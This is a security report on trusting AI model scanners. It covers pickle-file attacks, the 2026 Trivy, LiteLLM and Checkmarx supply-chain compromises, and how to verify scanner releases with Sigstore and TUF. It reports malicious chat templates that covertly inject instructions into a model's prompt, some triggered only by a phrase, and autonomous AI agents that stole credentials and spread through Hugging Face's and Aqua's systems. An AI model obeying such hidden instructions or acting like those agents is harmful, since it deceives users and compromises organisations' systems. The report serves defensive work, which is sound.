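# Trusting the tools that inspect AI models: verifying scanners and isolating analysis environments

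## Why do the tools that inspect AI models need checking themselves?

A model scanner is a program that inspects a stored AI model and reports whether it found anything dangerous. Organisations use scanners because many of them download models that other people have trained, which is cheaper than training their own from scratch. Most use Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, hosts the largest public collection of models. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the Hub on 26 November 2026. A repository is a set of files that an author publishes together under one name. The main file is the model file, which holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and sometimes code or configuration.

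People scan model files because some can run code on the computer that loads them. But a scanner is also downloaded software. It opens files that strangers wrote, often on a machine that holds passwords.

### What makes a model file dangerous

Many models come in pickle, the programming language Python's format for saving objects. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, saves weights in it by default. A pickle file is a sequence of small instructions, which Python follows one by one to rebuild the saved object. Most of the instructions create plain things such as numbers and lists. A few make Python import a function by name and call it, and the format doesn't limit which function. Whoever writes the file can therefore run commands on the computer that loads it. The official manual page, Python's *pickle*, warns "Only unpickle data you trust" and suggests simpler formats for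 untrusted data, such as JSON, a text format for plain values.

A model file tampered with in this way can still work. In *ModelScan*, McRee (2025) added a command to a sentiment classifier to read the stored credentials of a Google Cloud account. When McRee loaded the model, it ran the command and still made the expected prediction.

Hugging Face built the safetensors format to remove this risk. According to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file has a JSON header describing the weights, followed by the raw numbers, and the format is now the default for distributing models on the Hub. The file contains no instructions to execute. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the header's 100 MB limit stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory.

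Pickle files are still common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hub repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained them, and about 21% offered nothing else. PyTorch now uses a restricted loader by default, which permits only a short list of functions. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 15.4% contained a model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models keep working.

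A repository can be unsafe even when its weights are in a safe format. It can include Python files that run when a user agrees to load custom code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays a case that JFrog, which sells tools for storing and scanning software, found on 24 November 2026. An account had published a "model" with no weights, only malicious files, and the Hub showed no warning. Hidden instructions can also sit in the chat template, a small program that arranges a user's message into the text the model receives. Düzgün found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total, whose templates added instructions that the user never saw. All five were in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, but models in safetensors come with chat templates too. Dobler's *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle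 mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since blocked the five.

### One model file on its way into a company

Suppose a company wants a speech-recognition model that its author published as a PyTorch pickle file. The company processes new models on a CI runner, a machine that runs automated build, test and scan jobs. These machines often have access to passwords and access keys, because the jobs need them to fetch code and publish results.

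The first job downloads the file with Hugging Face's client program and records its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. The digest changes if any byte does, so the company can later check whether it still has the same file. The file's author may also have added a signature, cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Neither the digest nor the signature is evidence that the file is harmless. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that signatures guarantee a file's origin and not its safety.

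Scanners mostly rely on static analysis, which means inspecting a file without loading or running it. This is possible with pickle files because a program can list their instructions without carrying them out. The scanner picklescan compares the imports it finds with a list of dangerous ones. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, can instead accept only imports on a list of safe ones, as the firm explains in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). ModelScan, the tool McRee tried, flagged the altered sentiment model as critical. McRee repeats its makers' advice to scan a model before first loading it, after any further training, and before deployment.

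If the scanner finds nothing dangerous, a script converts the weights to safetensors. The script has to load the old file to do this, and unless it uses a restricted loader, any malicious instructions the scanner missed will run on the company's machine. Kellas and colleagues add that people often keep the pickle copy after conversion, so a malicious file can remain in storage beside the safe version.

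The company then tries the model out. Loading or running a file under observation is called dynamic analysis, and it is usually done in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. A test run reveals real effects that static analysis can only predict, but only those that occur during that run. In three of Düzgün's five models, the hidden instruction appeared only when the user's message contained a certain phrase, so a tester who never typed it would have seen an ordinary model. The libraries that load the model can also be faulty. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in a library for image-generating models that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

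Finally, the company puts the converted file into internal storage for its staff to fetch. Storage products often do some checking too. JFrog's scanner Xray covers pickle, GGUF and several other file types, and JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* cautions that Xray and Hugging Face sometimes classify the same model differently.

| Step | Example of a tool | What it can read | What it can change |
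|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Hugging Face's client program | The company's access token for the Hub, if it uses one | The local copy of the file |
| Scan | picklescan, ModelScan, Fickling | The whole model file | The verdict that lets the file through or stops it |
| Conversion | A script built on the safetensors library | The old file, which it must load | The weights that everyone will use from then on |
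| Test run | PyTorch and related libraries | The model and the test data | The test results, and whatever the sandbox leaves open |
| Internal storage | JFrog's Artifactory with Xray | Every model the company keeps | The files that staff download |

The table lists the access each tool needs. Most tools have more access than that, because a program normally gets all the permissions of the account that starts it. On an ordinary CI runner, the scanner needs only one model file, but it can often also read the keys to the company's code and cloud servers.

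### The scanning that Hugging Face does

The file in this example had already passed through several scanners before the company downloaded it. Hugging Face's documentation and its partners' announcements describe these layers:

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, scans every file each time an author commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.
- A pickle scan extracts the imports from each pickle file, displays them on the Hub beside the file and highlights suspicious ones.
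- JFrog supplies a scanner that tries to cut false positives (harmless files reported as dangerous). As Hugging Face notes in *Third-party scanner*, code inside a weights file is not always malicious, so JFrog's program analyses the code it finds before raising an alarm.
- Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, looks for attacks in pickle, in Keras (another model format) and elsewhere, as a second page titled *Third-party scanner* explains.
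- VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines, has shown its results on the Hub's file pages since October 2025, when VirusTotal (2025) announced the arrangement.
- TruffleHog searches new and modified files for passwords and keys that authors have uploaded by mistake, according to Truffle Security's *trufflehog partners with hugging face to scan for secrets*. This layer mainly protects the people who publish files.

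Hugging Face calls its pickle scan "not 100% foolproof", maintains the lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and leaves the final check to the user. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the absence of a warning doesn't mean the file is safe. A highlighted import doesn't prove an attack either. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model with over a million downloads that the pickle scan marked as suspicious. They had to review the model's operations and the source code of its library by hand to establish that it was harmless.

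The documentation is also partly out of date. The pickle page still describes safetensors as an experiment and states that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks. Cisco, which develops ClamAV and provides scanning for every public file on the Hub, has since announced that ClamAV does detect them. Cisco's newer account is probably the one to rely on.

A warning on a web page also reaches only people who visit the page. Protect AI found that a program that downloaded a flagged model received no warning and loaded the model. Hugging Face may have changed this since, but a company that downloads models automatically should have its program check the scan result.

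### Three ways the inspection can fail

The installed copy of the scanner may be malicious. McRee's instructions install ModelScan from Python's public package index without specifying a version or digest, as is usual for Python software. An attacker who gains control of a scanner's release process can deliver malicious code to everyone who installs it this way, as happened with Trivy, a widely used scanner for software vulnerabilities. That code then runs with whatever access the scanner has.

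Even a scanner that nobody has tampered with may wrongly report a file as clean. JFrog found three flaws in picklescan that let dangerous files through, and described them in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). Two arose because picklescan and PyTorch read the same file differently, so picklescan stopped with an error on files that PyTorch still loaded. In the third, picklescan matched names too narrowly and graded a dangerous import as merely suspicious. The maintainers fixed all three in version 0.0.31. ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious models on the Hub that Hugging Face's scanning had not marked as unsafe. Measured error rates for scanners vary widely.

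The file may also take control of the tool that opens it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack of this kind in July 2026, carried out through a dataset rather than a model file. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, then collected cloud credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models. A scanner faces the same risk as the processing software because it too must open whatever strangers upload.

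Each failure needs a different remedy. If the company had checked the digest of its copy of picklescan against the official release in August 2025, the check would have confirmed that the scanner was authentic. The scanner would still have contained all three flaws that JFrog found, because the fix came out on 2 September.

Better detection does not protect against a tampered copy of a scanner. Such a copy can report correctly on every model while sending the runner's keys to an attacker, and that accuracy would make people slower to suspect it.

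Isolating a scanner limits the damage a hijacked scanner can do, but it does not make its verdict trustworthy. If the company runs its scanner in a sandbox with no keys and no network connection, a file that takes control of the scanner cannot steal anything there. The file can still make the scanner report it as clean, and the next job will then load it on a machine with fewer restrictions.

### What a scanner adds to the trusted computing base

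Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for the set of components whose failure breaks the security of the whole system. "Trusted" here means that the system depends on the component, whether or not the component is trustworthy. The set includes the operating system that guards a company's keys, but not a text editor that cannot access them.

Before the company in the example installed a scanner, its trusted computing base for handling models included the operating system, the download client and the libraries that load the file. Installing the scanner adds the scanner itself, the packages it depends on, its list of dangerous imports and the channel that delivers its updates. The trusted computing base can also extend beyond the company's own machines. Cloudsmith, which sells private storage for software packages, gives an example in *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation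 attacks* of a rule that rejects any model Hugging Face's scan has not marked as safe. A company that relies on this rule alone has added Hugging Face's scanners to its trusted computing base.

Scanning can still be worthwhile, but a second scanner adds risk as well as protection. Suppose, for illustration, that each scanner misses one dangerous file in ten and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of shipping a malicious release. If either scanner can block a file and their errors are unrelated, the two together miss one dangerous file in a hundred. But the chance that at least one of them ships a malicious release in a given year roughly doubles, to two in a thousand. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because scanners that work from similar lists tend to miss the same files. For example, Kellas and colleagues built two test models that got past two leading scanners.

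JFrog calls picklescan a single point of failure because so many organisations use it. JFrog sells a competing product, but the reasoning holds for any scanner that many companies share, including JFrog's own. The damage from a failure depends largely on what the scanner can access. A scanner that can only read one file and write one report can still be wrong about that file, but it cannot leak the company's keys, so it is no longer part of the trusted computing base for protecting them.

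## What happens when a scanner's own release is malicious?

In March 2026, attackers took control of the release process of Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. For several hours, people who installed Trivy, or whose automated jobs fetched it, received a version that stole passwords and access keys. The stolen credentials then gave attackers access to other developer tools, including a popular library for calling language models. Trivy is not a specialised model scanner, but organisations run it in much the same way, as an automated job on a CI runner.

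### How projects fetch Trivy

Aqua distributes the scanner as an ordinary program and as a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Docker Hub is a large public store for such images. Aqua also publishes trivy-action, a ready-made scanning step that projects add to their automated jobs on GitHub, where many open-source developers keep their code. Trivy-action calls setup-trivy, a smaller step that installs the scanner.

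A project has to state which version of each component it wants. Many use a tag, a label such as 0.34.2 that points to one saved state of the code (a commit). Anyone with write access to the code can move a tag to a different commit, and maintainers move the "latest" tag on purpose with every release. A project can instead pin a component, which means naming the exact commit by its identifier or a container image by its digest. Both are computed from the contents, so they can't later point to different contents.

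### From a stolen token to a malicious release

*20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that the security firm Boost Security found a vulnerable job in Trivy's automation on 29 November 2025. On 27 February 2026, an attacker exploited Trivy's automation and stole an access token for aqua-bot, the account that automates work on Aqua's repositories. At least 33 jobs across those repositories used the token. StepSecurity dates the theft to 28 February and attributes it to an autonomous bot, which made the Trivy repository private and deleted every release from v0.27.0 to v0.69.1. According to Proulx, the bot was testing credentials stolen the day before.

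Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials, issuing new ones and revoking the old. Aqua Security admits in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the rotation was incomplete and that the attacker kept some access through credentials that still worked. According to the official advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the team did not revoke everything at once, and the attacker could have used a token that still worked to get the new secrets during the few days the rotation took.

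Proulx first wrote that nobody had replaced the aqua-bot token. He corrected this after another researcher noticed that a job depending on the token had failed six times in a row and then recovered on 1 March, as it would if someone had replaced the token. None of these accounts identifies the credential that let the attacker back in, and an independent timeline by ramimac (2026), *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise*, lists this as unresolved.

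At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker added the tag v0.69.4 to Trivy's repository, which started the project's normal release job. The tagged commit carried a real maintainer's name and changed the job to download malicious source code during the build and skip a check on the finished program. Aqua's own automation then published the program on GitHub, Docker Hub, two other image stores, and the repositories from which Linux users install packages.

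Around the same time, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags in trivy-action, and all seven in setup-trivy, to malicious commits. Proulx counts 75 of 76 for trivy-action, but in both counts 0.35.0 is the only tag the attacker did not move. Moving the tags affected even projects that had not updated anything. A job that had used trivy-action 0.30.0 for months ran different code the next time it started.

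Aqua's team noticed the attack that evening and began removing the malicious versions. It had no list of Trivy's users, so it relied on public posts to warn them. The attacker interfered with those posts. The aqua-bot account deleted the discussion thread about the February incident, and dozens of spam accounts flooded its replacement.

On 22 March, the attacker uploaded two more malicious images, v0.69.5 and v0.69.6, directly to Docker Hub with separately stolen credentials. GitHub had no matching releases. Later that day, internal Aqua repositories became public. Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access after the first clean-up.

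GitHub's advisory gives these exposure windows, all in UTC:

| Component | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy v0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, about 21:42 | About 3 hours |
| trivy-action tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | 20 March, about 05:40 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy tags | 19 March, about 17:43 | 19 March, about 21:44 | About 4 hours |
| Docker Hub images v0.69.5 and v0.69.6 | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, about 01:40 | About 10 hours |

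The start and end times in the table are uncertain. Proulx records malicious setup-trivy releases at 22:06 on 19 March, after the official window for that component had closed. The advisory warns that copies may remain in intermediate caches. A project that used either GitHub component should therefore check its logs for all of 19 and 20 March, as Aqua recommends.

### Why a scanner is a valuable target

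Projects usually set a scanner to run automatically on each change to their code, so a malicious release reaches them within hours, without anyone opening an attachment or approving an installation. According to Proulx, more than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to trivy-action.

Many of those jobs have access to secrets. The malicious trivy-action read secrets from the memory of GitHub's runner software and searched more than 50 file locations for cloud keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain whose name differed from Aqua's by two swapped letters. The malicious scanner program behaved similarly, and on developers' own computers it also left behind a program that kept running after the scan and checked for further instructions.

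The malicious script in trivy-action still ran the real scan, so the user saw nothing unusual. Roughly the first half of its 204 lines stole credentials, and the rest was the legitimate scanning code, which then produced the expected report. File access would also have been a poor warning sign, since a scanner has to read many files.

Kudelski Security's *Investigating two variants of the Trivy supply chain compromise* describes an investigation into stolen secrets for Amazon's cloud service, including the traces the attacker left in the victim's cloud logs.

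### Who was exposed and who was spared

If two projects ran Trivy in the same hour, one could run malicious code while the other did not, depending on how each specified the version. The table is based on GitHub's advisory.

| What the project used | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy by the tag v0.69.4, v0.69.5 or v0.69.6 | Exposed | The attacker created these versions |
| Trivy "latest" during an exposure window | Exposed | The tag led to a malicious version |
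| Trivy v0.69.3 or earlier | Spared | Only newer versions contained the malicious code |
| A Trivy image by digest | Spared | A digest matches only the original bytes |
| Trivy built from source | Spared | The release job fetched the malicious code during the build, so the main source code stayed clean |
| trivy-action by a tag from 0.0.1 to 0.34.2 | Exposed | The attacker moved these tags |
| trivy-action by the tag 0.35.0 | Spared | The attacker did not move it, for reasons that remain in dispute |
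| trivy-action by a safe exact commit from after 9 April 2025 | Spared | The commit cannot change, and it names an exact commit of setup-trivy |
| trivy-action by an exact commit from before 9 April 2025 | Exposed if it called setup-trivy during that component's window | The old code named setup-trivy by a tag |
| trivy-action with the scanner version set to "latest" | Exposed during the v0.69.4 window | The step downloaded the malicious scanner |
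| setup-trivy by tag | Exposed | The attacker moved all seven tags |
| setup-trivy by a safe exact commit | Spared | The commit cannot change |

Projects that had pinned trivy-action to an old commit received malicious code even though they had followed the standard advice. The trivy-action code they ran was genuine, but it fetched setup-trivy by tag, and that tag now pointed to the attacker's version. Pinning a component protects a project only if that component also pins everything it fetches. Trivy-action began to do so on 9 April 2025, but projects still pinned to an earlier commit did not get the change.

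A pin also locks in malicious code if the pinned version contains it. The attacker's altered release instructions pinned the malicious download step to an exact commit, which looked like careful practice. Proulx concludes that pinning helps only if someone has verified the commit.

Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs and Linux machines, gave its users a clean copy of Trivy even under the version number 0.69.4. Its official recipe builds Trivy from the published source, which did not contain the malicious files. The row on building from source therefore corrects Proulx's early report that Homebrew had distributed the malicious version.

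Delay also protected users of Aqua's commercial product, which contains a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the open-source releases and goes through a security review. That copy never included v0.69.4. Waiting before adopting new versions would have protected other users of the scanner too, but not those who referenced trivy-action by tag, because the malicious code arrived under version numbers that were months or years old.

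### The dispute over tag 0.35.0

According to GitHub's advisory, trivy-action 0.35.0 was unaffected because it was protected by immutable releases, a GitHub feature that locks a release against later changes. Trivy's maintainers enabled the feature for trivy-action on 4 March, shortly before publishing 0.35.0, so the older tags lacked this protection.

Aqua's post repeats that explanation and adds another from the security firm Socket, which would give the attacker reason to leave the 0.35.0 tag alone whether or not a lock protected it. The attacker built every malicious commit on top of the newest genuine code, which 0.35.0 already pointed to. Replacing the tag would have produced a commit that referred to itself, and might have drawn attention to the latest release.

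The post also reports that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside each poisoned tag. Aqua suspects that the attacker moved the tags first and then published locked releases from them. This fits the advisory, which says that after the maintainers deleted the poisoned tags, they could not reuse the names because GitHub treated them as immutable. They had to republish the genuine versions with a "v" in front of each number.

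Both explanations for 0.35.0 may be true. A record of a failed attempt to move the tag would show that the lock had stopped the attacker, but neither document mentions one. Aqua also credits the feature with protecting 0.35.0, but warns elsewhere in the same post that the badge "does not prevent tag force-pushing" (moving a tag by overwriting it). It is safest to treat the badge as evidence, at most, that a release has not changed since somebody locked it. The contents may already have been malicious at that point. Locking old releases also cannot prevent a malicious new one. The maintainers had locked Trivy v0.69.3, but the attacker published v0.69.4.

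### The tools compromised afterwards

Code in the Trivy attack contained the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group that steals credentials and extorts companies. Aqua notes that someone else could have planted the name, but considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, cited in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), the group plants malicious code in a developer tool, steals the credentials of other developers who use it, and then publishes malicious versions of their tools.

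#### KICS, March 2026

KICS, a Checkmarx product, scans the configuration files of cloud systems for security mistakes. Aqua's post incorrectly describes it as an Aqua product. According to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, attackers redirected 35 tags of its GitHub component on 23 March, between 12:58 and 16:50 UTC. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) found that the attackers also compromised all 91 tags of a second Checkmarx component, ast-github-action.

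The link to Trivy rests on Checkmarx's own investigation, which the forensics firm Mandiant supported. Checkmarx (2026) now states that attackers entered its GitHub repositories on 19 March because of the Trivy compromise. In older text on the same page, Checkmarx calls Trivy only "the likely vector". The link is well supported, although Checkmarx gives its written summary of the findings only to customers who request it.

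#### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library and server that gives programs a single way to call more than 100 language models. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, attackers published a malicious version, 1.82.7, to Python's public package index, PyPI, and soon after published another, 1.82.8. Both versions harvested credentials from the machines that ran them. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes.

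LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained the cause in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The project ran Trivy as a security check without pinning its version. Every step of its build pipeline shared one environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. A malicious copy of Trivy could therefore read passwords it did not need, and attackers used them to publish the two versions.

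Dholakia and Jaff describe Trivy's role in the LiteLLM compromise as their "present understanding", while GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) states it as fact. The mechanism and timing fit, so the link is probably correct, but Dholakia and Jaff do not say which malicious Trivy version ran or when. LiteLLM responded by separating its security scans from the jobs that publish releases. Its *Security Update* (2026) announced the first version from the new pipeline on 30 March.

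The number of victims is unclear. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK estimated 2,500 affected organisations and more than 430,000 automated pipelines. These figures cover those that could have been exposed, not confirmed thefts, and CloudSEK recommends independent verification. In August 2026, Australian police charged two men over alleged roles in TeamPCP. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports that the group's malicious code may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations.

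#### guardrails-ai, May 2026

Guardrails-ai, a Python package that checks the output of language models, is also a tool that people install for safety. On 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, that downloaded and ran further code whenever a program on a Linux machine imported the package. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* relays the project's explanation that someone stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start automated jobs, which exposed the credentials for publishing the package.

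The compromise is connected to Trivy through the suspected attacker, although the project's explanation, as Gurucul reports it, does not mention Trivy. In OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), Google's open-source security team attributes the compromise to a TeamPCP worm, a program that uses stolen credentials to infect every package its victim can publish. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* adds that a domain in that day's wider campaign displayed a message signed "TeamPCP".

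TeamPCP's involvement is a reasonable inference, but it isn't certain. Anyone can sign a message, and Krebs reports that source code for one version of the worm appeared online in May, which makes its later uses harder to attribute. It is possible, though less certain, that the employee's token was among the credentials stolen through Trivy.

### When stolen credentials keep working

Incomplete credential rotation let attackers return to Trivy, and similar failures recur in the later incidents. Suppose a team replaces its publishing password on Monday but does not revoke an old access token until Wednesday. If that token can reach the place where the team stores its passwords, an attacker who holds it can read the new password on Tuesday and still have access after the team finishes the rotation. Revoking all the old credentials at once closes this gap, but it also stops every job that depends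 on them.

A team can also overlook a credential. Proulx warned on 20 March that the malicious release job had had access to the key Aqua uses to sign some of its Linux packages, and that Aqua had not replaced this key since 2019. Aqua later reset all its credentials. The project's closing statement, itaysk (2026), *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, apologised to users and confirmed that no previously issued credential still worked.

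Checkmarx began rotating credentials in March but was attacked again. On 22 April, attackers used cached credentials to publish malicious versions of several Checkmarx tools, including a KICS image that stayed on Docker Hub for 28 minutes. The same day, attackers published a malicious command-line program for the password manager Bitwarden. Robert's *Checkmarx KICS compromised* reports that Bitwarden traced this to its use of ast-github-action. On 9 May, an altered Checkmarx plugin for the automation server Jenkins appeared, and Checkmarx believes that access gained in March made this possible too.

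*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, to a leaked master key for an internal tool. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the key went into a public repository. The team quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the tool and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker control of every repository.

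The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. It had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token for each step and published version 1.107.0 on 21 October. Wang concedes that the stricter rule might not have helped, since anyone with the owner's token could have removed it.

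The malicious package stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and that the attacker is unidentified. Wang's account does not involve Trivy, and the key leaked two months after the Trivy attack, so the two LiteLLM compromises appear to have separate causes. LiteLLM has traced the tokens the October attacker could have reached, but is revoking every token on all its internal systems and vendor platforms.

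## How can you check that a scanner is the one its makers released?

Every check on a downloaded scanner compares it with something the user already trusts, such as a digest, a key or the name of the account that released it. An attacker who can change both the scanner and what it is compared with can defeat the check. Stronger methods require the attacker to control more places at once.

### Checksums and pinned digests

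Many download pages publish a checksum, a digest that users can compare with the digest of the file they received. A match rules out a damaged download. The comparison also detects tampering by an attacker who altered the file on a download server but couldn't edit the page that shows the checksum. The user has to trust everyone who can edit that page. Anchore, which makes the vulnerability scanner Grype, cautions in *Verifying Downloads* that a checksum "doesn't verify that the file is authentic".

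Checksums would not have helped Trivy's users in March 2026 because, according to Proulx, the hijacked release job published matching checksums along with the malicious programs. Anchore now signs the checksum file for its own tools, so an attacker who can only edit the download page can no longer replace the file unnoticed.

A user who pins a digest keeps the reference copy in their own project's code, where an attacker who takes over the download page can't change it. This protected people who had pinned Trivy's container image by digest.

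The user still has to trust the copy from which they took the digest. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) illustrates this with the Go programming language. Go's tools record a package's digest at the first download and treat it as correct from then on, even if that first copy was malicious. To reduce this risk, the tools compare the first download's digest with one in a public database. An attacker can still publish a malicious version for everyone, but can't quietly give one victim a different file.

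Pinning also delays fixes, because a pinned scanner stays the same until someone changes the pin. ClamAV (2025) advises users of its container image to choose a tag such as 1.5, which is updated with each fix, rather than an exact version. This keeps the antivirus program up to date but loses the protection of a fixed digest. A project can avoid choosing between the two by pinning the digest and having an automated job propose each new one for review.

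### Signatures with a long-lived key

A maker can instead sign each release with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. GPG is the traditional program for this. The same public key works for all future releases, so the user doesn't need a new digest each time. An attacker who controls the download server but lacks the private key can't produce a valid signature.

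The user has to trust that the public key belongs to the maker and that nobody else has the private key. For Trivy's Linux packages, *Signature Verification* directs users to download the public key from a site that Aqua hosts through its GitHub organisation, which also holds the code. An attacker who controlled that organisation could replace both the package and the key. People who had imported the genuine key earlier would notice the mismatch, but new users would not.

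According to Proulx, the malicious release job also had access to the private key and wrote it to the runner's disk unencrypted. Anyone with a copy can sign packages on any computer, and users' machines will accept them until the users remove the key. Replacing a stolen key is also difficult because, as Sigstore's *Overview* points out, the maker has to convince users that the new key didn't come from the attacker.

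PyPI (2024) reviewed the old PGP signatures on Python's package index (PGP is the standard that GPG implements) and found that nobody could verify many of them. The index now checks signatures in its newer format at upload and rejects any it can't verify.

### How Sigstore signs a release

Sigstore is an open-source project, backed by the Linux Foundation, that replaces the long-lived key with an identity. The user no longer asks whether a particular key signed the scanner, but whether a particular account or automated job did. Most people use it through a program called cosign. A release on GitHub works like this:

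1. The release job obtains an identity token from GitHub. The token is a short signed statement of which repository, job and version tag the request comes from. A person signing by hand would get one from an email provider such as Google.
2. Cosign creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, and Fulcio records it in a public log.
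3. Cosign signs the release with the private key and then discards that key, so there is nothing to steal later.
4. Cosign sends the release's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns a signed timestamp.
5. The user downloads the release with its signature, certificate and log entry. The user's copy of cosign checks that the signature fits the file, that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the certificate names the expected identity, and that Rekor recorded the signing.

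Users often verify a release months after its certificate expired. The timestamp lets cosign confirm that the release was signed during the certificate's 10-minute lifetime.

Rekor makes tampering visible with a Merkle tree. The log computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until a single digest remains at the top. Changing any old entry would change the top digest, which independent monitors have already recorded. The tree also makes it easy to prove that an entry is in the log. Even with a billion entries, a user needs only about 30 digests to recompute the path from one entry to the top.

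The log doesn't prevent a malicious signing, though. Trail of Bits stresses that an attacker with a stolen identity can still add an entry, and that the log's value depends on somebody watching it. The firm has worked on rekor-monitor, a program that alerts makers when a new entry uses their identity. It could have alerted Aqua minutes after the hijacked job signed Trivy v0.69.4 with Aqua's release identity. But every genuine release triggers the same alert, so someone on the team would have had to notice that no release was due.

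Sigstore has its own trusted components, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* examines what an attacker would gain from each:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's account | Sign anything that account may sign | The maker can spot the entries in the log |
| The identity provider, such as GitHub | Sign as any identity from that provider | Makers can spot the entries in the log |
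| Fulcio | Obtain certificates for any identity | Sigstore can revoke trust in Fulcio's compromised key |
| Rekor | Falsify signing times and deny that valid entries exist | Monitors can detect deleted or inconsistent entries |
| Sigstore's root keys | Impersonate all of Sigstore's services | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore can't recover unless it regains control of the root |

For most scanners, the maker's account is the most likely target in the table. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes an extension to Sigstore that requires several independent proofs of identity before anyone can sign, so an attacker can't sign with just one stolen account. Its prototype added little overhead.

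Sigstore is most useful against an attacker who can replace files but can't sign in as the maker. On 22 March, for example, the attacker uploaded two malicious Trivy images directly to Docker Hub. GitHub lists a signature among the malicious v0.69.4 images but none for these two, so users who required a signature from Aqua's GitHub identity would probably have rejected both.

### Old versions and stolen keys

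A release's signature stays valid even after the makers find a flaw in the software. Suppose a scanner's makers sign version 11, learn that it misses certain dangerous files, and publish a repaired version 12. An attacker who controls a download server can keep offering version 11, which will still pass every signature check.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software update systems that addresses this problem. TUF's *Security* distinguishes several attacks of this kind. In a rollback attack, the user receives an older version than one they have already seen. In a freeze attack, the server hides newer versions. A mix-and-match attack combines files that the makers never offered together, such as a new program with an outdated dependency.

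TUF counters these attacks with signed lists of the current files. Each list has a version number and an expiry date. The user's update program saves the newest list it has received and rejects any older one, which stops rollbacks. If an attacker keeps sending the same list, that list eventually expires and the program reports a problem. The program still can't fetch an update that the attacker is blocking, but the user learns that one may exist. Another list records which versions belong together.

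TUF is also designed on the assumption that attackers will steal some keys. Keys for routine updates stay online for automated jobs, and each has limited authority. The root keys, which are used to authorise and revoke the others, stay offline, and each such change requires signatures from several root keyholders. Sigstore, for example, distributes its own keys this way and requires signatures from three of five keyholders. If each root key independently had a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of an attacker holding three or more would be about one in 100,000. Real thefts are not fully independent, which is one reason Sigstore spreads its keyholders across different organisations and places.

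Users can't add this protection on their own, because the scanner's distributor has to publish the signed lists. The software that reads the lists can also have flaws. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* records one in TUF's Go version, which did not properly check for rollbacks and could accept older software. TUF also offers little protection if an attacker takes over a release process that also signs the lists.

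### Checking Trivy v0.69.2

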